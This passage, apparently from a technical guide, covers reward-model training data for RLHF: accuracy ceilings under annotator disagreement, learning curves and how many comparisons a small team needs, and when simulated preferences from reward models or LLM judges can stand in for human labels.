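| Four labels: two to two | 10% | 19.5% |

On 200 pairs, the team would see about 20 even splits if the labels were equally noisy on every pair, and about 39 if labelers chose at random on half of them. It already has two labels for each pair, so the test needs 400 more labels.

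The team can also test for equal noise without collecting more labels. If noise is equal across pairs, the model's expected accuracy cannot exceed 84.6% on any group of pairs chosen without looking at the labels. The team can therefore check the 100 test pairs with the largest gap between the model's scores. Matching the labels on 95 of them would rule out equal noise. A lower figure would show little, because the pairs with the largest score gaps may not be the clearest ones.

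Real data will usually fall between the extremes, and annotators also differ in care and skill. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes statistical models for this situation. One family, based on a method Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates each item's most likely true label together with each annotator's reliability. A later model, GLAD, also estimates each item's difficulty. Such models need annotators to have labelled many of the same items, which may not be the case in a small dataset.

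Even with several labels per item, the estimate of the ceiling depends heavily on the method. Averaging the majority's share of the votes overestimates the ceiling when each item has few votes. If three people label items by tossing coins, the majority has 75% of the votes on average, although the true share is 50%. Inoshita examined a dataset of emotions in text with about 3.4 annotators per item, and estimates of the ceiling ranged from 61% to 74% depending on the estimator. Inoshita therefore recommends reporting a range, and using one group of annotators to estimate the ceiling and another to test the model, because otherwise chance errors in the labels affect both figures.

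A model that scores clearly above its ceiling needs an explanation. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) calculates that if annotators would give the more popular label only 60% of the time, any classifier has almost no chance of scoring over 80% on 100 items. Inoshita treats such a result as a warning sign. The ceiling may be too low, the test labels may have leaked into training, or the two figures may refer to different kinds of label. PrivacyAlign could raise a false alarm for the last reason. Its model's accuracy of 83% is higher than the 78.1% agreement between individual annotators, but that accuracy is measured against the combined verdict of at least three annotators per test pair, which is less noisy than one person's label.

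All of these corrections assume that annotators make their mistakes independently. If so, label errors can only lower the model's measured accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that a model's accuracy against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on its true accuracy. When annotators share mistakes, the assumption fails, and a model can learn those mistakes from the training labels and then get credit for repeating them in the test.

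*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) tested how label errors affect measured accuracy by adding errors to a labelled dataset of tweets and training a model on each version. With random errors, the model's accuracy on clean labels stayed high. With more realistic errors, taken from annotators who had disagreed with the final label, accuracy on clean labels fell while accuracy on the flawed test labels appeared to rise. Collecting more labels from the same people does not solve this problem. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether a language model can replace human annotators, says that any test relying on human labels is limited by biases the humans and the model share.

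## Working out how many training comparisons are needed

The invented team's accuracy ceiling is between 74% and 84.6%, so more training data could raise its model's accuracy above 68%. Labels are expensive, so the team should estimate the gain before buying more. The usual method is to draw a learning curve, a plot of held-out accuracy against the number of training comparisons.

### Drawing a learning curve

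The team shuffles its training prompts and trains reward models on the first 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,500 comparisons. Each subset contains the smaller ones, so the difference in accuracy between one size and the next comes from the added comparisons. The team reshuffles and repeats this with several random seeds. It plots the average accuracy at each size, with an interval, using a logarithmic axis for size so that every doubling has the same width.

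The learning rate and the number of passes through the data need tuning on the development set at each size, because settings that suit 1,500 comparisons may work badly for 100. In one set of experiments in *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), two passes gave higher held-out accuracy than three, but three gave a higher score on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. A team that fixes the number of passes in advance may therefore get a different curve from one that tunes it.

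The spread between seeds at 1,500 comparisons understates how much the result would change if the team collected a fresh 1,500, because every seed trains on the same pairs and only the starting weights and the order of training differ. At 100 comparisons, the seeds train on mostly different pairs, so the spread also reflects the choice of pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues drew a new split into training and test data for each of their 30 seeds, so their spread includes some of this variation.

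Adding seeds doesn't reduce the sampling error of a fixed test set. Suppose accuracy across the team's five measurements rises by 1.8 percentage points per doubling of the training data. With 500 test pairs, each measurement has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. If these errors were independent, the 95% interval for the slope would run from about 0.45 to 3.15 percentage points per doubling. Even if the starting accuracy of 68% were exact, the team might need between 3,600 and 700,000 training comparisons to reach 72%.

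In practice the errors partly cancel, because all the models are tested on the same pairs. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the range narrows to between 4,100 and 39,000. Rotating the test set until each of the 2,000 comparisons has been used for testing would roughly halve the standard errors. The team can probably find out whether accuracy is still rising, but it can't forecast accuracy two doublings ahead with much confidence.

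If the ceiling is 74%, the curve must also flatten before about 15,000 comparisons, because a straight line through 68% with a slope of 1.8 would reach the ceiling there.

If the model learns only to prefer the new assistant's style, the curve could jump to about 67% after the first few hundred comparisons and stay there, as if the model had learned all it could. The team should draw a separate curve for the roughly 167 test pairs in which people preferred the old assistant, because a model that judges only by style will get all of them wrong.

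### Rates from earlier experiments

Two early OpenAI projects measured how quickly a reward model's accuracy improves with more human comparisons. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to answer questions using web search. They collected about 21,500 comparisons, trained their final reward models on around 16,000 and kept the rest for evaluation. Doubling the number of training comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 points. Doubling its parameters raised accuracy by only about 0.4 points, so matching the gain from twice the data would have taken a reward model about 23 times larger.

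The other project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), trained reward models to compare summaries of Reddit posts. According to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), the 2020 paper estimated a gain of 1.1 points per doubling, up to about 65,000 comparisons. Shen and colleagues also drew their own curves for four public datasets. The steepest was for SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, where the average gain per doubling was between 2.4 and 4.7 points depending on the model.

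For the running example, these rates imply very different budgets.

| Gain per doubling | Measured on | Training comparisons needed to go from 68% to 72% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 points | Summaries | 18,700 |
| 1.8 points | WebGPT answers | 7,000 |
| 2.4 points | SafeRLHF, lowest average | 4,800 |
| 4.7 points | SafeRLHF, highest average | 2,700 |

One reason WebGPT's rate may not hold for another team is that its annotators saw each answer with passages quoted from web pages. Nakano and colleagues argue that checking a claim against a quoted source is easier than checking it from scratch, and that this raises agreement between annotators and lets a model learn more from the same amount of data.

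When annotators disagree more, measured accuracy rises more slowly, even if the model learns just as fast. Under the equal-noise assumption of the previous section, the team's measured accuracy is 0.154 + 0.692a, where a is the share of pairs in which the model picks the truly better response. If measured accuracy rises by 1.8 points, a has risen by 2.6 points. If the annotators agreed on only 65% of pairs instead of 74%, the same improvement in a would raise measured accuracy by 1.4 points.

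The base model matters too. Shen and colleagues found that their models with 7 billion parameters gained less from each doubling of the training data than those with 350 million or 1 billion. A minimum of 2,000 comparisons, also the size of the invented team's dataset, comes from an optimization experiment with simulated labels, so it doesn't establish how many human labels are needed either.

### Margins and coverage

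In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) offer a theory of why reward models trained on datasets of the same size can differ so much in accuracy. They assume a target scoring rule exists and call the difference between its scores for two responses the margin. A reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin. An error of 0.5 leaves the order unchanged when the true margin is 0.8, but can reverse it when the margin is 0.2.

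The size of the error depends on how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test, a property Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity. If neither of the invented team's assistants ever asks the user a clarifying question, two scoring rules that differ only in how they treat such questions will fit all 2,000 comparisons equally well, and more data from the same two assistants will not distinguish them. The two rules may then rank answers differently when they come from a third assistant that does ask clarifying questions.

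To define connectivity, take two scoring rules f and g that the reward model could represent, and let Δf and Δg be the margins they give to a pair. In a form that applies to any set of test pairs, connectivity is

λ = the smallest possible value of E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / E_test[(Δf − Δg)²],

where E stands for an average over pairs and the minimum runs over all choices of f and g. A small λ means that some pair of rules looks almost identical on the training comparisons but differs on the test.

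Pukdee and colleagues then prove a lower bound on accuracy. For any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true margin of at least k) − D × C(n) / (k²λ),

where D is a constant and C(n) is a complexity term that typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows. The average squared error in the margins is at most proportional to C(n)/λ, and the share of pairs with an error above k cannot exceed that average divided by k².

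In this bound, halving the connectivity quadruples the number of comparisons needed, and halving every margin multiplies it by sixteen. These are worst-case guarantees, so they indicate which properties of the data matter but don't predict how many labels a real team will need.

Pukdee and colleagues also tested the idea on four real datasets. They took 10,000 pairs from each dataset and used them to train a separate linear head on top of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model whose weights they kept fixed. They tested all four reward models on the same pairs from UltraFeedback. The table gives averages over five seeds.

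| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback (general instructions) | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The best training set beat the worst by eight points, a gain that would take 23 times as much data at WebGPT's rate of improvement. SHP had the smallest margins but beat both safety-related datasets, plausibly because of its high connectivity. UltraFeedback, which had large margins and fairly high connectivity, did best.

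However, the experiment covered only four datasets, and the two factors don't explain every difference between them. PKU-SafeRLHF had a slightly smaller average margin than HH-RLHF and only about a quarter of its connectivity, yet its accuracy was no lower. The test labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so the experiment measured agreement with that model's scores rather than with human judgements.

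Connectivity depends on which responses the annotators compare, not on which one they choose, so a team can estimate it for several possible batches of pairs before paying anyone to label them. However, with a small dataset, the comparisons may not cover every direction in the model's representation. Llama-3.1-8B represents each response as 4,096 numbers, so 1,500 comparisons always leave some directions uncovered. The raw estimate for a linear head would then be zero unless the team first reduced the number of dimensions or added a penalty.

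### Label noise and the value of volume

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping a share of the training labels in four public datasets. They describe reward models as unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong, which overstates the models' robustness. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. But if the peak is 70%, random guessing, which is 50% accurate, would reach 71% of it. A model that keeps 95% of that peak has fallen to 66.5%, losing 3.5 of its 20 points above chance, and one that keeps 79% has fallen to about 55%.

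A rough calculation accounts for the milder losses. If a share p of labels is flipped at random, each label carries about (1 − 2p)² times as much information about a small margin as it would without the flipping. At p = 0.3 that factor is 0.16, so 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 1,600 unflipped ones. This is equivalent to halving the dataset about 2.6 times, a loss of about 3 to 5 points at the rates OpenAI found.

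The same reasoning shows how much careful annotation helps. Under equal noise, the information per label is proportional to 2 × (agreement rate) − 1. If clearer instructions raised the invented team's agreement rate from 74% to 80%, that quantity would rise from 0.48 to 0.60, adding as much information as collecting 25% more comparisons.

Label noise also shrinks the gaps between scores, as in the earlier HH-RLHF experiment, which can improve calibration. In Shen and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, because the original model had been overconfident.

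Counting pairs can overstate how much information a dataset holds. When Bao and colleagues trained on scientists' rankings of five hypotheses, adding the six pairs implied by the four neighbouring ones led to severe overfitting, with accuracy of about 90% in training and less than 60% in testing.

HelpSteer2, with about 10,000 pairs, is the usual example of a small dataset that competes with much larger ones through careful annotation. Shen and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers of the leading models on the original RewardBench had used between 10,000 and more than 700,000 examples. These models also ranged from 8 billion to 340 billion parameters, so the leaderboard does not isolate the effect of annotation quality. In their own more controlled experiments on the same benchmark, models trained on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF did better than those trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, and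 adding data from the same source often did not improve results.

Some evidence suggests that much larger datasets help. Shen and colleagues cite Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, whose reward models were still improving at 2.9 million examples. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, from 2025, were trained on about 26 million pairs selected through human and automated checks. Bao and colleagues chose three leading reward models from RewardBench 2, and two of them were Skywork-Reward-V2 models. Large volume evidently helps with broad public benchmarks, but the same two models matched scientists' judgements of hypotheses only 49% to 55% of the time.

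Pooling related data can help when a domain has little data of its own. Bao and colleagues trained a general model on all their fields and specialized models on single fields. In chemistry, which supplied 3% of the papers, the general model was more accurate on all three qualities that scientists rated. Its accuracy on feasibility, for example, was 59%, compared with 48% for the specialized model. In biology, which supplied 68% of the papers, the specialized model was more accurate on all three. A team with a few hundred comparisons in a new domain should therefore try adding its older data, and test the result only on the new domain.

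### Making a small dataset go further

One way to save labels is to fine-tune a strong existing reward model on the new comparisons instead of starting from a plain language model. The learning curve then needs a point at zero comparisons, showing the existing model's accuracy before fine-tuning. If that model already scores 65% on the team's test pairs and reaches 70% after training, the 1,500 comparisons have added 5 points, not the 20 points between chance and 70%. The starting model may also have seen the test prompts, especially if they come from a public dataset, since developers often combine these. One of the models that Shen and colleagues tested, the chat version of Llama 2, had already been trained on part of HH-RLHF.

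Another approach, from Kaufmann and colleagues, sorts comparisons by a sign of how strong each preference is, then trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score differences. They tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. When agreement among the four was the sign of strength, the method scored 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2 than the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and it matched that loss with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the annotators' own statements that a preference was clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and using the time they took to decide did not help.

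This method needs 700 pairs where the ordinary loss needs 1,000, but it doesn't save labels, because four judgements on each pair add up to 2,800. The experiment also used a dataset with four judgements per pair for the ordinary loss, so it doesn't show whether 2,800 pairs with one label each would have done better. The method looks most useful to a team that already has repeated labels, and the invented team has none on its training pairs.

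A test of such a method should include a version with random strengths. Kaufmann and colleagues found that even this version beat their main baseline on MultiPref's test pairs. They attribute the gain to the new loss reducing overfitting, but the gain did not carry over to RewardBench 2.

Annotators can also choose the best of several responses. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, paired the best of N responses with a random one from the rest. A larger N widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because average responses are rarely compared with each other. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs made with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary pairs. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce.

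This saving depends on counting each choice of the best of 16 responses as one label. A reward model made those choices without error. Pukdee and colleagues write that a knockout tournament finds the best of N in at most log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. A tournament among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 tournaments would take 30,720, almost four times the 8,192 comparisons they are supposed to replace. The method might still save time for images, which people can scan together. For long answers, the team should measure accuracy against annotator hours.

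A third option is to generate extra training data from the pairs the team already has. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, did this without writing new text. They converted each response into a language model's internal representation, trained a small network to compress and reconstruct these representations, and added random noise to the compressed versions. They then paired variants of preferred responses with variants of rejected ones. Their theory guarantees the original order only if the noise and the reconstruction error are small compared with the margin between the two responses, so synthetic copies of close pairs are the most likely to have the wrong label.

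Tao and colleagues expanded a set of 1,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF eightfold. They used each reward model to choose the best of 16 responses and scored the choice with a Skywork reward model. The average score rose from 1.43 to 2.20, compared with 1.93 for the best method that generated new text. Adding noise without the trained network brought almost no gain.

Because none of these scores came from people, the improvement could partly reflect closer agreement with Skywork's scoring, and a team would have to confirm it on held-out human comparisons. The team should also train the compressing network only on the training pairs, since otherwise information about the test responses can leak into the synthetic data. The synthetic variants add no human judgements, so the model cannot learn from them about kinds of response that the original 1,000 pairs left out.

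Finally, a team can choose which pairs to label. In active selection, it trains a first model, then sends annotators the unlabelled pairs on which that model is uncertain. The results so far are modest. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* tried this with several reward models at once and found it no better than choosing pairs at random. Shen and colleagues selected pairs whose two responses differed most in meaning. This often helped their smallest model but made little difference to those with a billion parameters or more.

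Pairs that the reward model is uncertain about are often close in quality, so annotators disagree on them. A team that selects these pairs may therefore spend its budget on the noisiest labels. To measure the benefit of selecting them, the team needs to train a second model on the same number of randomly chosen pairs and compare the two models on a randomly drawn test set. A test set of selected pairs would contain too many hard cases to reflect ordinary use.

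### Comparing the model with untrained alternatives

A learning curve doesn't show whether the team needed to train a reward model at all. To find out, the team should run at least two alternatives on the same test pairs: an LLM judge (a language model prompted to compare responses) and an existing reward model with no further training.

Bao and colleagues compared their trained models with existing reward models and LLM judges on their 5,000 test pairs. The trained models scored 62% to 69%, while the existing reward models scored 47% to 55%. The LLM judges scored 30% to 55% when they rated each hypothesis separately, partly because they gave nearly identical ratings to everything. They scored 53% to 61% when they compared two hypotheses directly.

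The direct comparison is the fairer baseline, and it makes the benefit of training look smaller. Bao and colleagues report an average gain of 14 points over the strongest baselines. The biology model leads the best direct judge by about 8 points on novelty, 3 on feasibility and 6 on the probability of being true, although its figures cover only biology while the judges' figures cover all fields. The direct judges also changed their answers when Bao and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning, so a team should average over several wordings and both orders of the responses. These judges date from 2025, so a team should use a current model instead.

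In the running example, suppose an LLM judge agrees with the annotators on 71% of the test pairs. At 1.8 points per doubling of the training data, the team's reward model would need about 4,800 comparisons to match the judge. With fewer, the team would have reason to choose the reward model only if they wanted a lower running cost or needed numerical scores. If the judge scored 66% instead, the reward model would be ahead by two points, a difference too small to establish with 500 test pairs.

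## Using simulated preferences when human labels are scarce

With 500 human-labelled test pairs, the hypothetical team cannot tell whether one reward model is two percentage points more accurate than another. It also cannot afford a second dataset to find out how much its results depend on the first. Simulated preferences are comparisons that a program, an answer key or another model labels instead of people. They are cheap enough to help with both problems. The team could train a reward model on each of a hundred simulated datasets of 1,500 pairs, then test every model on another 50,000 simulated pairs.

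An experiment with simulated preferences shows how a training method behaves with labels from one source. Whether the method behaves the same way with human labels depends on how closely that source's labels resemble them. Researchers mainly get simulated labels from tasks with known answers, larger reward models, and LLM judges.

### Tasks with known answers

Researchers can turn a task with a known answer into a preference task by pairing a right answer with a wrong one. Askell and colleagues assembled nine datasets of pairs, eight of them from tests or answer keys and one from human rankings of summaries.

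| Dataset | Better item in each pair | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | The function that passes its tests | Binary |
| Lambada | The correct last word of a passage | Binary |
| Commonsense morality, deontology, justice, virtue (four ethics datasets) | The correct verdict on an action, statement or character | Binary |
| Utilitarianism (fifth ethics dataset) | The more pleasant of two scenarios | Ranked |
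| HellaSwag | The most sensible continuation of an event | Ranked |
| Learn to Summarize | The summary that annotators preferred | Ranked |

Askell and colleagues compared reward models with imitation learning, which trains a language model on only the better item in each pair and then ranks items by the probability the model gives them. The reward models were much more accurate on ranked datasets, where items lie on a scale, but only about as accurate on binary datasets, where each item is either right or wrong. A team that tests its method on pass-or-fail tasks could therefore conclude that comparisons add little, even though most open-ended responses differ by degree. On the code dataset, the two methods may also have tied because the models had already trained on a great deal of Python, which made imitation hard to beat.

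To build the code dataset, Askell and colleagues took about 500,000 Python functions with tests, kept only the definitions and descriptions, and had language models write new versions. Both functions in each pair came from a model. If they had paired human-written code with failed attempts by a model, a reward model could have scored well by recognizing machine-written code. All of HellaSwag's wrong answers are machine-written, so a high score on it may partly reflect this shortcut.

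Known answers also let a team check the response that a reward model ranks first out of many. Askell and colleagues generated 100 versions of each test function and ranked them by score. If N is the number of versions, the one in position i has the highest score in a random group of k with probability

C(N − i, k − 1) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up these probabilities for the correct versions gives the chance that the reward model's top choice among k is correct. For some models this chance did not rise steadily with k, which Askell and colleagues call a robustness failure. A team would need people to judge all 100 versions to find the same fault with human labels.

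They also used the datasets to study the intermediate stage of training on public pairs, which came from votes on Stack Exchange (5.8 million pairs) and Reddit (1.1 million) and from Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism (1.4 million). After fine-tuning on only 500 pairs, models with more than about a billion parameters were considerably more accurate if they had this intermediate training, while smaller models did not benefit. With 5,000 fine-tuning pairs, the large models still benefited, but less.

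Pre-training on the public pairs worked better in a binary format than in a ranked one. In the binary format, if answer A had more votes than answer B, the model learned to score A higher with the label "good" in front of it than with the label "bad", and the reverse for B. After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, average accuracy was 5 points higher with binary pre-training than with ranked pre-training. After 5,000 pairs, it was 2 points higher. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model pre-trained on rankings has to unlearn an order that doesn't fit the new task.

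They tested this explanation on 676 two-letter symbols with an arbitrary ranking. They pre-trained models on scrambled versions of the ranking, then fine-tuned them on the original. The more scrambled the first ranking, the more pairs the model needed during fine-tuning, and with enough scrambling it did worse than a model with no pre-training. Binary pre-training worked about as well as pre-training on a moderately scrambled ranking. Such a clean test would hardly be possible on real tasks, because nobody can scramble human preferences by a known amount.

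Success on these tasks does not show that a method will learn open-ended quality. A function can pass its tests and still be hard to read, and an answer key does not show which of two correct explanations helps a user more. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. As the data and models grew, the loss fell on tests with planted errors and, for larger models, on many tests with verifiable answers. The loss showed no clear trend on tests of subjective preference.

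Wang and colleagues found that progress on tests with known answers did not predict agreement with subjective judgements. They think style is part of the reason, because their models became more neutral about style as they grew, while the labels in some of the subjective tests favoured longer or richer responses. If so, the labels may be partly at fault. The pre-training helped once they fine-tuned the models on human preferences. Scores on many subtasks rose by more than 5%, and the gains were larger when human data was limited (the smallest of the three datasets had 7,000 samples).

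### Labels from a larger reward model

A team can simulate human preferences between open-ended responses by taking labels from a gold reward model, usually one much larger than the model the team is training. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, built one from Gemini Pro, a Google language model, and trained it on Anthropic's public comparisons. It matched the human label on 75.5% of held-out pairs about helpfulness and 74.8% of those about harmlessness.

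To label a new pair, the simulator scores both responses, converts the difference into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and draws a label at random with that probability. Two draws for the same pair agree 62% of the time on average. By the earlier calculation, the accuracy ceiling on these labels is therefore between 62% and 74.5%. On human data, the response the simulator scores higher is the one people chose about 75% of the time. Since a random draw sometimes picks the other response, the simulator's labels would match people's choices less often.

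Dwaracherla and colleagues used the simulator to compare ways of choosing which pairs to label. The best method picked two responses that each had some chance of being the best, given the learner's uncertainty. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance of random selection with 30,000. This reduction is far larger than those in the previous section's active-selection experiments, but the same simulator was used to label the training pairs and evaluate the results.

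Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, repeated the approach with a simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and a policy with 9 billion parameters. Their method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. They also project that it would need only a million labels to match ordinary RLHF trained on a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond the 200,000 training prompts in their experiment. No person judged the responses used to calculate the win rates, so the result shows that the method learns the simulator's preferences faster, but not how much of the gain would remain with human annotators.

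A gold reward model is still useful to a small team because its scores are known. The invented team could label its own assistants' answers with a strong public reward model, add noise, and train on 1,500 of the noisy labels. It could then count how often its model picks the response with the higher gold score, and check whether its corrections for label noise give the same figure. The team can't do this check with human labels, because nobody knows which response is truly better. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues use gold labels in a similar way to study overoptimization.

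### LLM judges as simulated annotators

A simulator can also consist of LLM judges. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses one so researchers can compare training methods cheaply before paying for human labels. It has 13 simulated annotators, five based on GPT-4 and the rest on two older OpenAI models. Their prompts differ in format, examples and the number of pairs presented at once, and two include a preference for longer or shorter responses. Because the judges often chose whichever response came first, Dubois and colleagues randomized the order.

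Simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of pairs, while another person agreed with that majority on 66%. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, compared with $300 for labels from crowd workers. For training labels, but not for the agreement comparison, half of the simulated verdicts were replaced with coin tosses, which flips a quarter of all verdicts.

Dubois and colleagues then ran the whole process twice, once with simulated labels and judges and once with human ones. The table gives the share of responses that beat those of a reference model, Davinci003. The standard error of each figure is about 1.7 points.

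| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-n responses) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 example answers | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 36.6% | 37.9% |

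Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two processes. That figure includes systems they did not train, such as GPT-4 and an untuned base model, which differ so much that almost any judge would order them correctly. Without those systems, the correlation is 0.94, because the two processes rank the six methods in the table in the same order except for one adjacent pair.

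Two of the six methods do not use preference labels. The other four ranked in the same order with simulated and human preferences, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This is good evidence that large differences between methods in simulation also hold with human preferences, but weaker evidence that small ones do. In simulation, PPO's lead over best-of-1024 is only about one standard error.

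The win rates carried over from simulation to the human experiments less well than the ranking of methods did. In simulation, PPO lost to the reference model slightly more often than it won, but in the human experiments it won 55% of the time. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy was also ten times larger in the human experiments, so a team that switches to human labels will probably need to retune its settings.

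The simulated annotators' average preferences were also similar to people's. People chose the longer response 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64%. When only one response contained a list, people chose it 69% of the time and simulated annotators 63%. But similar averages are weak evidence of agreement on individual pairs. If people and simulated annotators chose the longer response at these rates but their choices were otherwise independent, they would agree on only 53% of pairs.

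### How closely newer judges match people

Results since 2025 vary widely by task. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 response pairs, and language models agreed with people about as often or more often, up to 90%. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared simulated and real choices in 78 design tasks. The most popular option was the same in only 53% of them, and the distributions of choices differed detectably in 44%.

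*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) replaced some human ratings with a language model's and measured how consistent the annotators were as a group. Consistency hardly changed for film ratings but fell for fact-checks of political claims. A simulator that works for one kind of judgement may therefore fail for another, even one that seems more objective.

Better models can agree more closely with human judgements. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge accepted 43% of the cases that people rejected. Adding a sentence that asked for conservative judgements raised Cohen's kappa from 0.40 to 0.48, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.5 reached 0.59.

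The paper treats the kappa of 0.72 between human experts as the ceiling for these figures. As in the PrivacyAlign comparison, this makes the model look better than it should, because its kappa measures agreement with a majority vote, which is less noisy than one person's judgements.

LLM judges and people can also agree for different reasons. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that their patterns of preference for long answers with citations differed substantially. Response length and the year of the cited work influenced the judges in some datasets, and the differences between judges and people varied by dataset.

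### How simulated labels can mislead

Many simulated labels contain too little noise. The language models in *TaP* agreed with each other on more than 90% of pairs, well above the human rate. At the hypothetical team's agreement rate of 74%, a human label carries about half as much information about a close pair as a noise-free label. A learning curve drawn with noise-free labels would therefore underestimate the number of comparisons the team needs by about half.

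Dubois and colleagues showed that leaving noise out of simulated preferences can reverse a practical conclusion. With human labels, optimizing harder against the reward model improved responses up to a point and then made them worse. Training on labels from 13 noisy simulated annotators reproduced this decline. Training on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt that gave the same answer every time did not, even though that prompt agreed with people slightly more often than the pool of 13. A researcher relying on the single prompt would have concluded that optimization could safely continue much longer, and that best-of-1024 was much better than PPO. Adding label noise alone seemed enough to restore the decline, although the effect was strongest with all 13 annotators.

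The same noise makes the simulator a poor source of training data. People preferred responses from a PPO model trained on the noisy labels over the reference model's only 43% of the time, about the same as before PPO. The rate was 50% with labels from the single GPT-4 annotator and 55% with human labels. Noisy simulated labels are therefore better suited to comparing methods, and consistent ones to training a model for release.

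Noise-free labels probably also exaggerate the benefit of choosing close pairs to label. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) used a gold reward model both to label pairs and to judge the trained policies, with GPT-4 as a second judge. Labelling the pairs with the smallest predicted margins worked better than labelling random pairs. The policy's predictions were right on only about 55% of the small-margin pairs, which suggests that many were close calls. A fixed reward model labels close calls consistently, but people often disagree about them, so the advantage could shrink or disappear with human annotators.

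To add a realistic amount of noise, the team can flip 15% of the simulated labels, which is its annotators' error rate under the equal-noise assumption. This works only if the simulator answers consistently before flipping. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators already varied, and after 25% of their labels were flipped, the labels differed from their own majority 43% of the time, compared with 35% for human annotators.

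Random flips also add as much noise to clear pairs as to close ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 13 language models on texts from 14 studies and found that disagreement between models and people was concentrated in the texts on which people disagreed with each other. Drawing labels from the Bradley–Terry formula would be closer to this pattern. The team can run both versions to check whether its conclusion depends on which pairs get the most noise.

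The simulator's preferences may also be too easy for the reward model to represent. The symbol experiment is an extreme case, because a single ranking explains every label. Dwaracherla et al. and Asghari et al. made their simulators much larger than the models that learned from them, so that the learner could not simply copy the simulator. But the simulator and the learner both still use the Bradley–Terry formula. The simulated preferences contain no cycles, and no group of annotators consistently wants something different from the rest.

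Dwaracherla and colleagues draw each simulated label independently from the same scores, and they describe the varying labels as similar to those from a pool of raters. But a real annotator who likes short answers will prefer them again on the next pair, so a test on these simulated labels cannot show how a reward model handles lasting disagreements between people.

A simulator and the reward model trained on its labels may also share biases. Christian (2026) compared ten public reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* and found that those built on Llama models gave higher scores to words about agency, while those built on Gemma models gave higher scores to words about communion. The difference remained when the preference data and training method were identical. If the simulator and reward model come from related base models, the reward model may have some of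 the simulator's biases before preference training begins, and so seem to learn them quickly.

LLM judges and reward models may also share preferences that people don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared responses that differed in one feature, such as jargon or vagueness, and found that both kinds of model disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall. Suppose a simulator disagrees with people on 10% of the team's pairs because of jargon, and the reward model makes the same mistake. The simulated labels would count the reward model as correct on those pairs when human labels would count it as wrong, so the simulation would overstate accuracy by 10 points. *AltRA-Test* includes a simulation of this kind, in which people and a language model tend towards the same wrong label.

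### Validating a simulator with a few hundred human labels

The invented team can run a basic check with the data it already has. It should write and adjust the simulator's prompts using only its training pairs, then have the simulator label the 500 test pairs. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* recommends at least four annotators and 80 items for this kind of test. With 80 pairs, an agreement rate of 70% has a margin of error of 10 points, so the test would catch only a badly wrong simulator. With 300 pairs, the margin is about 5 points.

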